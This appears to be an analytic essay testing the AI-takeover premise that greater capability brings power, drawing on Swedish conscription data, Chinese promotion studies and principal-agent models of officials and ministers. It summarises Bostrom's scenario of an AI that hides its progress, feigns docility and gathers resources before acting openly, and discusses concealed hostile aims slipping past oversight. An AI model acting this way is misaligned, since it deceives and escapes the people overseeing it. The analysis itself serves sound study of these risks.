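# Does superior competence convert into political authority? Historical evidence on expert rule

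## The claim that capability brings power, and how history can test it

Competence and political authority often belong to different people. Ministers approve policies that their civil servants understand better. Parliaments write the laws under which central bankers set interest rates, and in many countries generals take orders from civilians who have never commanded troops. Political scientists, economists and historians have studied how far people with superior knowledge or skill come to control the decisions around them, how they do so, and what stops them.

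Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that AI systems could gain control over human affairs against the wishes of humans, an outcome they call takeover. Their argument assumes that any actor far more capable than those around it will end up with power over them. AI is only a few decades old, but able people have worked close to rulers for as long as states have existed. The historical records of four groups are full enough to test the assumption: civil servants working under ministers, central banks, cabinets of experts, and military governments.

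### The premise as its defenders state it

The best-known version of this premise comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Many animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws than people, but Bostrom argues that people dominate the planet because their brains have a slightly larger set of faculties, which let them pass on culture and accumulate technology over generations. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. An entity much more intelligent than humans would learn and invent faster and plan better, so Bostrom expects it could become extremely powerful.

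Bostrom grants that an early version of such a machine may be strong in calculation and hopeless at politics. But a system with enough skill at improving AI could build the abilities it lacked, including political acumen. Bostrom lists six relevant "superpowers": amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic production. All six are relative to what others can do. A system has the research superpower, for instance, only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. In Bostrom's illustrative scenario, the system improves itself, then hides its progress and acts docile while it gathers money, computers and human helpers. It moves openly once it no longer needs secrecy. It might also hijack political processes, although Bostrom thinks that route may be needlessly slow.

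Yudkowsky and Soares, in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describe intelligence as predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen outcome. They warn readers not to think of "artificial book smarts". One of their examples is the chess program Stockfish, which steers the game towards checkmate whatever its human opponent tries, short of turning the program off. Stockfish plays far better than its owner but has no power over the owner, because its superiority is limited to chess. To take over, an AI system would need superiority that extended to preventing people from turning it off.

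In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales gives a more cautious account of how AI systems might gain power. Progress could accelerate as AI tools help to build better AI and as profits pay for more research. AI systems would then outperform people in many fields, might outnumber them, and would be part of armies and economies. Some would pursue goals, and since money and technology help with almost any goal, those systems would try to acquire more of both. They might succeed because of their ability and numbers, provided they could coordinate, and because people would already have given them considerable power. In this account, superior ability is only one source of power, and delegation by people is another. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

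### How a definition can empty the premise

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noticed a weakness in the claim that capability brings power when someone asked him to define intelligence. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), he recalls answering that it was the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The questioner replied that Donald Trump would then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel adds that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived by the same standard.

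If intelligence means success in reaching goals, no case could count against the premise that the more intelligent actor ends up with power, and so no case could support it either. Most large goals require other people to comply, so success in reaching them already includes a good deal of power. If a dull minister dismisses a brilliant adviser, this definition makes the adviser the less intelligent of the two.

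Bostrom's superpowers come close to this. A system with the social manipulation superpower can, among other things, persuade states and organisations to adopt a course of action, and a system with the strategic one can overcome intelligent opposition. Defining them by success at tasks makes sense because nobody could infer from an IQ score of 6,455, Bostrom's example, what a machine could do. But the definitions leave open whether a machine that excels at research or programming would also excel at strategy and manipulation, which is a question of fact. "Steering" has the same problem unless someone measures it separately from its results in politics, as chess ratings do for chess.

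Patel also considers a narrower definition of intelligence as skill with abstract concepts. Under this definition, the premise is no longer empty, but it looks weak. Patel observes that "the physicists are not running the world" and suspects that extreme power correlates less with this kind of ability than with height. Patel offers no data for this guess, but it could be tested because ability is defined independently of power.

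### Where the critics break the link

Patel thinks power comes mostly from authority and trust, which lead large numbers of people to cooperate with whoever has them. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, and training an AI system to be very good at coding does little to give it a comparable position. Patel concedes that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, and expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, as able societies have outcompeted others. One reader replied that a great physicist may be foolish about social matters, but an AI system could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people and run as thousands of cooperating copies. Such a system is hypothetical, so the reply doesn't refute Patel, but it does show that the example of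 physicists is weak evidence. Senior officials, central bankers and generals are a harder test of Patel's view because their expertise is in parts of government rather than in physics.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose keeping capable AI systems from becoming powerful ones. Instead of intelligence, they discuss capability and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, thanks to better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the fear of AI into two claims, that growing capability gives AI systems more power and that more power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capability is likely to increase indefinitely, but want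 to prevent it from bringing power. People who fear superintelligence tend to think that nobody can keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they try to ensure that a powerful system would not act against human interests.

They propose familiar tools: audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and the security rule that nobody gets more access than a task requires. They also expect organisations to demand reliable performance in minor matters before trusting a system with consequential decisions. Finally, they predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If that is correct, it would close one of Bostrom's main routes to power.

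The expectation about organisations can be checked against history, since governments have put human experts on probation for centuries. It also has a gap, because a patient but disloyal subordinate can show the same ability and good conduct under observation as a loyal one. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem in which testers have the advantage of being able to examine a system's internals. They exclude military AI from their analysis, so their case does not extend to power that rests on force.

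Other critics dispute the comparison with animals. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that brains grew much more before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom likens the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse; Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a closer comparison. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that individual intelligence explains little of what people can do. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average American can order drinks from across the ocean. Within a modern society, a person's power varies with whether others employ them, listen to them, pay them or elect them president, and people could decline to grant AI systems such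 positions. Grace does not find this reassuring, because AI systems may well be better than people at absorbing what a society knows and at coordinating with one another.

### Terms

The owners of a block of flats with a failing boiler might elect one of themselves to chair a committee, which then hires a heating engineer. The engineer has *competence*, meaning skill at the tasks an office or field requires, whether or not the person holds any office. The chair has *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide. Law, rank or appointment can confer that right, but here it comes from the owners' vote. In economics, the committee is called the *principal*, who delegates a task, and the engineer is the *agent*, who carries it out and often knows more about it than the principal does.

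Suppose the engineer recommends a new boiler and the chair, unable to judge, signs. The chair keeps formal authority, but *real authority*, meaning actual control over the decision, has passed to the engineer. Only a disagreement would show whether the engineer also has *power*, the ability to get one's way, including against the wishes of others. The engineer has power if the chair wants the old boiler patched but the engineer still gets a new one installed, perhaps by declaring the old one unsafe. If the chair can simply ring another firm, the engineer has very little power. When the bill comes, the owners pay their shares because they accept that the committee may charge them. This is *legitimacy*, the belief of those who obey that the ruler is entitled to be obeyed. An engineer who demanded payment directly from the owners would probably collect nothing, despite being just as competent.

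Power in this sense is close to what Bales calls power-over, the ability to get people to do what they otherwise would not. It is narrower than the ability to modify one's environment. An engineer who diverts a river may have no power over the minister who ordered the work. Power-over can be harmless, as in an example Bales borrows of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Much of the authority that societies give to experts is of this kind, and examples of it do not by themselves support fears of a takeover, which happens against people's wishes.

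### Being right and being boss

Whether experts *should* rule is a different question from whether they do. The philosopher David Estlund has written the standard warning against deriving a right to rule from knowledge. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones those are, but he denies that this gives them authority: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the mistake the expert/boss fallacy. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critical review, lays out the argument whose final step Estlund attacks: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule.

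In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) adds that some further principle would have to connect expertise to authority. He argues that expertise can justify authority only if the claim to expertise is generally acceptable. Caplan thought this came close to a circular defence of democracy and replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us".

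The two sides are arguing about legitimacy in a moral sense. Enoch explains in *On Estlund's democratic authority* that a state is legitimate in this sense if it may permissibly issue and enforce commands because of the process that produced them. A government can have this legitimacy whether or not its subjects believe it does. Plenty of people have ruled without any right to, so Estlund's argument cannot show that experts will fail to take power, but it does suggest one reason they might find it hard. If many citizens ask "what makes you boss?", an expert who gives orders based on expertise alone will meet resistance and have to overcome it by some other means.

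### Three claims that evidence could defeat

Grace separates two ideas that the premise tends to run together. One is that whoever has more overall control today will have a still larger share tomorrow. The other is that whoever is more *intelligent* today will have a larger share tomorrow, even if a rival starts with more money, allies and standing. The premise needs the idea about intelligence, and Grace knows of no reason to expect it to be true. For the purpose of testing, it breaks down further:

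- Ability raises the chance of holding power.
- A large enough advantage in ability makes power likely even against resistance.
- Power gained in this way lasts.

The claim that ability raises the chance of gaining power is a modest one about averages, so it can be true even if many able people never come near office and many rulers are mediocre. It would fail if later office-holders had scored no higher than everyone else on tests of ability taken early in life, such as school or military tests. It would also fail if they had scored higher only because they came from richer or better-connected families. Even if the claim were firmly confirmed, it would give the argument about AI only limited support, because a better chance of reaching office falls far short of control.

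The argument depends mostly on the claim about resistance. Evidence against that claim would be open disagreements in which the agent knew far more than the principal, but the principal won easily by dismissing the agent, asking a rival or ignoring the advice. Such cases would be significant only if they formed a regular pattern, and more so if principals beat the most expert agents as easily as the moderately expert ones.

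However, history covers only part of the relevant range of gaps in ability. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might be as far above an average human in intelligence as the human is above a beetle or a worm, and no minister has ever faced an official with that kind of lead. (The Spanish conquerors of the Americas had a wide technological lead, but they were armed outsiders.) Grace doubts that differences among people are as trivial as this comparison implies. In chess, by Grace's rough figures, about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale separate the best players from the worst, while somewhere between 400 and 2,800 separate an amateur from a player making random moves. If that is typical, the human record can indicate whether power grows with the gap in ability, but not what happens when the gap is enormous.

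For takeover to be the catastrophe that Bostrom describes, power must also last. Bostrom thinks humanity would get only one chance, since an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent anyone from replacing it. He writes that any attempt to stop a system with a decisive advantage would fail, while a system without one may hide its intentions until it is stronger. Among humans, it would be evidence against the claim if experts who gained office or real authority usually lost it once a crisis passed, a law changed or their principals learned enough to do without them. Cases of soldiers seizing power and then giving it up would also count against it. Cases where people used their position to eliminate the means of removing them, by rewriting a statute, choosing their successors or disarming their rivals, would support it.

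### Missing failures and missing ambition

Biographers write about advisers who gained power through a ruler and seldom about equally able deputies who never gained it, so a collection of famous cases will show competence and power together nearly every time. People also tend to credit those in high office with the ability to match. Judgements of ability made after the fact therefore partly measure power, which brings back the circularity in Patel's first definition. The solution is to begin with a group whose membership does not depend on the outcome, such as everyone who entered a civil service in a given year, or every attempted coup, including those that failed.

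Experts without power may also never have wanted it. Physicists, for example, may lack political power because people who want it seldom take up physics. Bostrom gives several reasons why people and states with an advantage hold back from using it: they have a limited appetite for resources, they dislike large gambles, they observe rules about what one may do to others, and conspirators fear that a smaller group among them will turn on the rest. Bostrom argues that an AI system need not share any of these. So a long history of experts who deferred to politicians is weak evidence that they would have lost a fight. Disputes in which the expert plainly tried to prevail are better evidence, as when a central bank defies a finance minister or a general sends tanks to the parliament. But institutions can also produce reluctance, which then acts as one of the checks on experts' power. A civil service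 that promotes people who accept their ministers' decisions, for example, will fill its top ranks with such people.

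## Do abler people rise to positions of power?

For decades Sweden examined nearly every young man for military service, usually at 18. The army gave him a written reasoning test, and a psychologist might interview him about his school, friends and hobbies. The surviving records cover men born from 1951 onwards, who were tested before they had university degrees, careers or political office. Two teams of economists matched the scores to what the men went on to do. Their results are a good test of whether ability raises the chance of holding power, because future politicians took the same examination as other men.

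### Swedish politicians

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the scores to the records of over 200,000 people who ran for municipal or national office between 1982 and 2010. Each man had a cognitive score from 1 to 9, much like an IQ score. Men who scored at least 5 also received a leadership score on the same scale, based on the psychologist's view of their maturity, energy, initiative and emotional stability.

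Men in higher offices had higher cognitive scores. The average man scored 5.1, men who ran for a municipal council and lost 5.6, councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. Members of parliament were thus 0.84 standard deviations above the population average, equivalent to an IQ of about 113. Leadership scores rose in the same order, from 5.3 in the population to 6.8 in parliament. Women did not take the army's tests, but Dal Bó and colleagues also compared people's incomes with those of others of the same age, education and line of work. Politicians of both sexes were well above average by that measure too, women if anything slightly more so.

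The study also compared politicians with other elite groups, using men of working age in 2011:

| Group | Leadership score | Cognitive score |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Mayors | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Members of parliament | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Medical doctors | 6.5 | 7.4 |
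| Academic economists | 5.9 | 7.0 |

Mayors' scores exactly matched those of the heads of medium-sized companies. Doctors and academic economists scored higher than the politicians on reasoning, but the economists' leadership scores were close to those of ordinary councillors. This is consistent with Patel's remark that physicists do not run the world. However, the politicians were also clearly above average at reasoning, which fits less well with his suspicion that abstract ability has almost nothing to do with power.

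Dal Bó and colleagues describe a steady rise in ability with political power, but the pattern is less clear at the top. They report that members of parliament score higher than mayors, even though Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament.

To check whether family background explained the pattern, the economists compared politicians with their own siblings. Councillors' lead over their siblings was 70% as large as their lead over the population in cognitive score and 78% as large in leadership score, so most of the advantage belonged to the individual rather than the family. Councillors' fathers had almost exactly average incomes. Parliament was more exclusive, as 24% of its members had fathers in the highest occupational class, compared with 10% of the population.

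In Sweden, even politicians in local parties with almost no chance of winning a full-time post were considerably brighter than their neighbours, which suggests that many of them simply wanted to serve. Standard economic models predict instead that able people will avoid politics because they can earn more elsewhere, and Swedish mayors did earn about a third less than company heads with identical ability scores. Candidates at the top of the ballot had higher scores than those at any lower rank, and this sorting by parties appeared stronger where elections were close. Able people in Sweden therefore reached office largely because party colleagues put them forward and voters accepted the list.

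### Chief executives and the people who could have replaced them

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the same army records to study business in *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018). They had scores for 1.3 million men, of whom about 26,000 ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a company with assets above 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion) scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability and 92% on the psychologist's score, and was taller than 74%. On a combination of the three traits, weighted by how well each predicted becoming a chief executive, he ranked above 95% of men.

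The remaining 5% amounted to more than 60,000 men with a better combination of traits than his. Some had become doctors or academics and may never have wanted to run a company. But about 18,000 had gone into corporate management, more than 100 for every head of a large company. Lack of ambition is unlikely to explain why so few of them got to the top, since they had chosen the right career. A large company has only one chief executive, so most of the people who could do the job can't have it.

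Nearly a third of the heads of large companies had a cognitive score of 6 or lower, compared with three-quarters of all men. Adams and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they conclude that the traits appear necessary, though not sufficient, for reaching the top. The three traits also accounted for only about a tenth of the pay advantage of the median head of a large company, who earned more than 99.9% of the population.

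Some chief executives gained their position through family ownership, either by founding the company or by inheriting the role. They scored about half a standard deviation lower in cognitive ability than those running companies without a controlling family. The economists suggest that families compromise on ability by choosing from a small pool of relatives, or that family members have other assets, such as connections and early experience of the business.

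### How much difference intelligence makes

Most research on the subject uses smaller groups and looser definitions of leadership, such as who emerges as the leader of a group or how well others rate a manager. In *Intelligence and leadership*, Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004) combined 151 samples in a meta-analysis and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation rose to 0.27 after they corrected for range restriction. People who are already managers, for example, differ less in intelligence than the general population, which makes the correlation look weaker among them. Judge and colleagues concluded that, even after this correction, the relationship was considerably weaker than researchers had thought.

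A worked example shows what 0.27 means. Suppose that one person is two standard deviations above average in intelligence, an IQ of about 130, and another is exactly average. To predict the first person's standing in leadership, multiply the lead in intelligence by the correlation:

0.27 × 2 = 0.54

The brighter person should stand 0.54 standard deviations above average in leadership. Individuals vary around such predictions with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.27²), or about 0.96, so the difference between two people varies with a standard deviation of 0.96 × √2, or about 1.36. If leadership follows the usual bell curve, the brighter person will rank above the person of average intelligence only about 65% of the time, despite the large gap in their intelligence.

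Under the same assumptions, someone four standard deviations above average in intelligence would outrank the average person about 79% of the time. This calculation assumes that each extra point of intelligence helps as much as the last, which some psychologists doubt.

### Can a leader be too clever?

In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that a leader's influence should rise with intelligence up to a point and then fall. Cleverer people solve problems better, but followers may struggle to understand them. A leader only slightly brighter than the group is easy to understand, but more members are clever enough to find fault. Simonton assumed that people can understand someone up to about one standard deviation above them. Balancing the two effects, he calculated that the ideal leader would be about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points, brighter than the group's average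 member.

*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested the theory on middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. Subordinates, peers and bosses rated how often 379 managers did things people associate with good leadership, such as inspiring others or setting a strategy. The researchers had intelligence scores for 171 of them from a supervised 12-minute test. Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then declined. The theory had predicted a peak at about 124, and the difference could be due to chance.

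The curve appeared in eight of the ten kinds of good leadership that the team measured, and it remained after they controlled for personality, age, sex, company and country. The theory also predicted that managers far above or below the ideal would show the most bad leadership, such as avoiding decisions, but the team found no such pattern. The evidence for the decline is thin because only about 40 managers were above the peak, judging by the group's average IQ of about 111 and the spread of their scores.

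The ratings measured reputation, and the researchers warn that a manager can be effective without seeming so, citing American presidents as an example. In Simonton's earlier work, estimates of presidents' intelligence correlated at 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance, but the brightest presidents had entered office with the narrowest victories. This is suggestive evidence at best that voters and historians reward different things, since there were only about 40 presidents and no test scores.

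The Swedish data show no sign of a similar penalty in business. Figures reported by Adams and colleagues imply that men who scored 7 for cognitive ability were about 2.4 times as common among the heads of large companies as in the male population, and men with the top score of 9 were about four times as common. There were only around 150 such executives, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a steep fall at the top scores would probably have shown. Antonakis and colleagues expected the peak to be much higher for chief executives, whose work involves more strategy and less day-to-day contact with staff.

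Simonton also assumes that very clever leaders do not simplify what they say, because simplifying would sound condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. A leader who could speak plainly without giving either impression would avoid the part of the penalty that comes from being hard to understand.

### Performance and connections in China

Swedish parties compete for votes, which gives them a reason to promote able candidates. The Chinese Communist Party has no such competition, and its senior officials largely decide who joins them. Economists and political scientists have long disagreed about what these officials reward. One camp holds that the party promotes provincial leaders who deliver economic growth. The other emphasises factions, networks in which a senior patron helps juniors rise. *Are Factions Self-Enforcing Contracts* (2016) explains that the juniors implicitly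 agree to fight on the patron's side in the party's internal struggles, which are the greatest danger a senior official faces.

Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, tested the theory that Chinese officials rise by delivering economic growth. They studied the Central Committee, a body of a few hundred senior officials from which the top leadership comes. The party does not publish a full ranking of the committee's members, so the researchers estimated each member's rank from partial information. They found no evidence that strong growth had led to a higher rank at any party congress since China's economic reforms began, but ties to top leaders did help.

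Competence still counted for something. Shih and colleagues found that education and success in collecting provincial revenue also helped officials to rise. Raising money is a skill the central government needs. They interpret their findings as evidence that the party promoted people who met the immediate needs of the regime and its leaders, rather than those who did most for the economy.

Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015) argue in *Political Selection in China* that performance and connections work together. The 2013 version of the study, which covered provincial leaders from 1993 to 2009, found that leaders whose provinces grew faster economically were more likely to be promoted, and that this link was clearly stronger for those with connections to top politicians. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, the economists wrote that reaching the top required both connections and a good record.

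Jia and colleagues offer loyalty only as one plausible explanation of the evidence. An able subordinate is useful to a senior politician but might one day replace him, so some rulers prefer weaker colleagues. If a shared past makes the subordinate loyal, the politician can promote him for his ability at less risk. They also found that performance and connections reinforced each other more when the provincial leader was younger relative to his patron, which would fit this explanation if a much younger man is less of an immediate rival.

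The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. If growth helps mainly officials with connections, an average over all officials will understate its effect on that group. The studies also measured different outcomes, rank within the Central Committee in one case and promotion from provincial office in the other.

In China, competence may help officials least in the promotions that bring the most power. *Does Performance Matter?* (Landry, Lü and Duan, 2018) proposes that economic performance counts for more in promotions at lower levels of government than at higher ones, even after allowing for connections. This would give the party competent administration from its many local officials while keeping potentially disloyal people away from the top. The research group MacroPolo, summarising recent scholarship, likewise reports that ties to the top leader strongly improve an official's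 chance of joining the Central Committee, while growth and revenue seem to matter more for lower-level officials.

The Swedish studies measure ability with a test taken at 18, but none of the Chinese studies here has a comparable measure. They rely on provincial growth, which depends on a province's location, its industries and the money it receives from Beijing as well as on its leader's skill. A well-connected official might obtain an easier province or more generous funding, and the resulting growth would look like ability.

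### Winning a post and winning a dispute

The Swedish scores are good evidence that ability raises the chance of holding power in one rich democracy. They are much weaker evidence about what a very large advantage in ability would do, because the army gave its top cognitive score to everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above average. A man with an IQ of 127 and a man with an IQ of 160 would receive the same score.

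Almost everyone in these studies also needed someone else's approval. Swedish parties ranked their candidates, boards hired chief executives, and Chinese leaders promoted their juniors. The researchers measured how often the people making these choices picked able people, and for the middle managers they measured only what colleagues thought of them. None of them observed an able person trying to get their way against someone with the authority to refuse. The 18,000 talented Swedish managers below the top may have deferred to their chief executives or quietly run the companies for them, and we can't tell which from their test scores.

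## How officials' knowledge gives them influence over ministers

Early in the twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that trained officials usually get the better of the politicians they serve. A minister arrives knowing little about the department's work and leaves after a few years, while the officials know the files and stay. Weber thought the political master was like an amateur facing experts, whether that master was a parliament, an elected president or a hereditary king. He wrote that when Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees to abolish serfdom, officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

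According to Weber, officials also protect their advantage over ministers by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret well beyond what their work requires. He added that they prefer a badly informed parliament because it is weak, and wrote that "the dictatorship of the official is on the advance" (quoted in Beetham, *Bureaucracy*, 1997).

But Weber also warned against inferring power from usefulness, in the chapter that Gerth and Mills translated in *From Max Weber*. Slave economies could not have run without slaves, yet the slaves did not rule them. He also made an exception for private businesses, which know their own trades better than officials do and can often frustrate attempts to regulate them. Later researchers tried to work out when officials' knowledge gives them influence rather than merely making them useful.

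### The bureau as sole supplier

The economist William Niskanen, who had worked in the US Defense Department, built a formal model of the officials' advantage in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). In his model, a bureau is the only supplier of a service and alone knows what it costs. Its head wants the largest possible budget, since pay, rank and patronage tend to grow with it. The legislature knows what the service is worth but can only accept or reject the package the bureau offers.

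Suppose a coastguard wants patrol boats, which cost 6 million dollars each. The first boat is worth 9 million to the legislature, the second 7 million, the third 5 million and the fourth 3 million. A legislature that knew the cost would buy two boats, paying 12 million for boats worth 16 million. But the coastguard offers four boats for 24 million or none at all. Four boats are worth exactly 24 million, so the legislature has no reason to refuse, and the coastguard uses the 4 million surplus on the first two boats to cover the loss on the other two. In the standard version of Niskanen's model, the bureau likewise ends up twice as large as it should be.

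Gary Miller and Terry Moe replied in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (1983) that Niskanen had made the legislature too passive. Although the bureau is the only seller, the legislature is the only buyer and writes the rules of the sale. It can hide how much it wants the service and make the bureau quote a price per unit first. In the example, the coastguard could then sell a third boat only by quoting 5 million or less, which would not cover the boat's cost. The coastguard might still overcharge by quoting 7 million, but it would sell two boats rather than four.

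The coastguard knows as much about costs in both versions, but a different side makes the final offer. Niskanen's bureau therefore grew too large because of a bargaining rule as well as its knowledge. *Delegation, Control, and the Study of Public Bureaucracy*, a review of the field, describes how research after Niskanen's generation turned to theories of how politicians use their authority to shape agencies.

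### Signing what the official proposes

A minister who has the right to reject a proposal may still sign whatever officials submit. Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. In their model, a principal and an agent must choose among several projects that look identical at first. Some would be disastrous, so neither party picks one at random. Both investigate, and the principal learns the payoffs of all the projects with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. Each probability depends on that party's effort.

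A principal who learns the facts chooses the project she likes best, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent learns them, he recommends his own favourite, and she accepts because it is still better for her on average than doing nothing. The agent therefore has real authority with probability

(1 − E) × e

If a busy minister has E = 0.2 and a well-informed official has e = 0.8, the official decides in practice (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 64% of the time, despite having no formal authority. The minister decides 20% of the time, and in the remaining 16% neither knows enough to act.

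The minister does better by deferring to the official when she doesn't know the facts herself. If his favourite project brings her half of what her own favourite would, deferring gives her an expected 0.2 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.52 of the best possible result, compared with 0.2 if she ignores him. When both know the facts, which happens in 16% of cases (0.2 × 0.8), her choice prevails. In this model, the official gets his way only when the minister doesn't know enough to dispute his choice.

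Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that increase an agent's real authority:

- **Overload.** A minister with more matters to supervise investigates each one less. Officials then have more reason to prepare proposals, since she is less likely to overrule them. If E fell to 0.1 and e rose to 0.9, the official's share of decisions would grow from 64% to 81%.
- **Urgency.** A short deadline leaves time for only a cursory check. Company directors who see the annual report for the first time at the meeting usually have to approve it.
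- **Several masters.** If many principals share the benefit of good supervision, each may leave the work to the others. Principals who disagree, however, may check more carefully and veto more often.

The model also gives a reason for the secrecy that Weber described. Suppose an official has a file that would help the minister investigate. If she learns the facts, she will choose her own favourite project, which brings him only a fraction of the benefit he would get from his own favourite. If she doesn't, he gets his favourite with probability *e*, so he gains from sharing the file only if that fraction exceeds *e*. The official with *e* = 0.8 would share it only if the minister's choice gave him more than 80% of the benefit of his favourite. By this reasoning, the better informed an official is, the closer his aims must be to the minister's before he will help her judge for herself.

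Sometimes an official can act without asking, and the minister can only stop the work afterwards. The *override cost* is what she would lose by overruling or dismissing the official. If stopping a half-built road costs 10 million, she will tolerate any road that she considers less than 10 million worse than the one she wanted. An official can therefore gain room to act by becoming harder to overrule or dismiss, even if the minister knows everything about the project.

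### Taking advice or handing over the decision

Even a minister with plenty of time cannot simply ask an expert for the truth if the two want slightly different things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much such an expert can credibly tell the minister. In the standard example, an unknown number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It might be the right height for a flood barrier, where 0 means no barrier and 1 means the tallest that anyone could build.

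Only the expert knows the number. The minister wants the barrier's height to match it, while the expert wants the barrier to be taller by an amount *b*. This *b* is their *divergence*, the gap between what the principal (the minister) and the agent (the expert) want. Each judges how bad an outcome is by the square of its distance from their preferred height, so large errors matter much more than small ones.

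Suppose b is 0.1 and the right height is 0.5. If the minister believed exact figures, the expert would report 0.6. A minister who expected this would subtract 0.1, which would lead the expert to add more, and so on until exact figures carried no information. Rough statements can remain credible, because changing one shifts the minister's decision a lot and may overshoot what the expert wants. Crawford and Sobel proved that the expert in effect reports only which interval the number falls in.

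With b = 0.1, the expert can credibly say only "low" or "high". To find the dividing line *s*, note that a minister who hears "low" will choose the middle of the lower interval, s/2, and one who hears "high" will choose the middle of the upper one, (1 + s)/2. An expert who sees exactly *s* wants s + 0.1 and must be indifferent between the two messages, so s + 0.1 must lie halfway between the minister's two choices:

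s + 0.1 = (1 + 2s)/4, which gives s = 0.3

The minister therefore builds to 0.15 or 0.65. Three messages are impossible because each interval must be 4b = 0.4 longer than the one below it, and three such intervals would not fit between 0 and 1.

For a number spread evenly over an interval, the average squared error from choosing the middle is the length squared, divided by 12. Weighting the two intervals by how often each occurs gives the minister's expected error:

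0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 ≈ 0.031

If the minister lets the expert decide, the barrier is always exactly 0.1 too tall, and the squared error is 0.1² = 0.01, about a third as large. Using the formulas in Ottaviani's *The Economics of Advice* (2000), which treats the same case, one can compare advice and delegation at other levels of divergence:

| Divergence (b) | Messages the expert can credibly send | Error if the minister decides on advice | Error if the expert decides |
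|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.40 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.160 |

Once b reaches 0.25, none of the expert's advice is credible. Without it, the minister's best choice is 0.5, with an expected error of 1/12. Delegating gives an expected error of b², which is smaller until b reaches about 0.29. Between 0.25 and 0.29, the minister should therefore let the expert decide, even though the expert's advice would be worthless.

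The minister does slightly better by limiting the expert's discretion. At b = 0.1, the best rule lets the expert choose any height up to 0.9, which lowers the error from 0.01 to just under 0.009. But to set the limit, the minister must know what the expert wants.

The results change in Ottaviani's model, where an adviser can't tell whether a client will take a recommendation literally. If half of all clients do, an adviser with b = 0.1 can exaggerate by 0.2. Sceptical clients subtract the 0.2 and learn the exact truth, but literal-minded ones suffer a squared error of 0.04, four times what it would be if every client were literal-minded.

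Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that delegation is advantageous well beyond this example. A principal prefers to let a better-informed agent decide, rather than ask for advice, unless their aims conflict too much relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. *Theories of Delegation*, a survey of such models, calls delegating to people with similar goals the ally principle.

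Knowledge therefore gives an expert real authority mainly when the expert and the minister want nearly the same thing. A wider gap in knowledge allows their aims to differ more. If the barrier's right height could lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the minister would tolerate twice as much divergence before preferring to decide alone. But the minister grants this authority expecting to benefit, so it is poor evidence that the expert could take power against resistance.

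The minister also has to judge the divergence, *b*, correctly. A minister who believes that *b* is 0.1 when it is 0.4 will delegate, and the resulting error will be 0.16, almost twice that of deciding without the expert's information. The basic models rule out this mistake by assuming that the principal knows *b*. An expert who can hide a hostile aim could receive authority that a better-informed principal would have refused.

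### How much officials' information moves politicians

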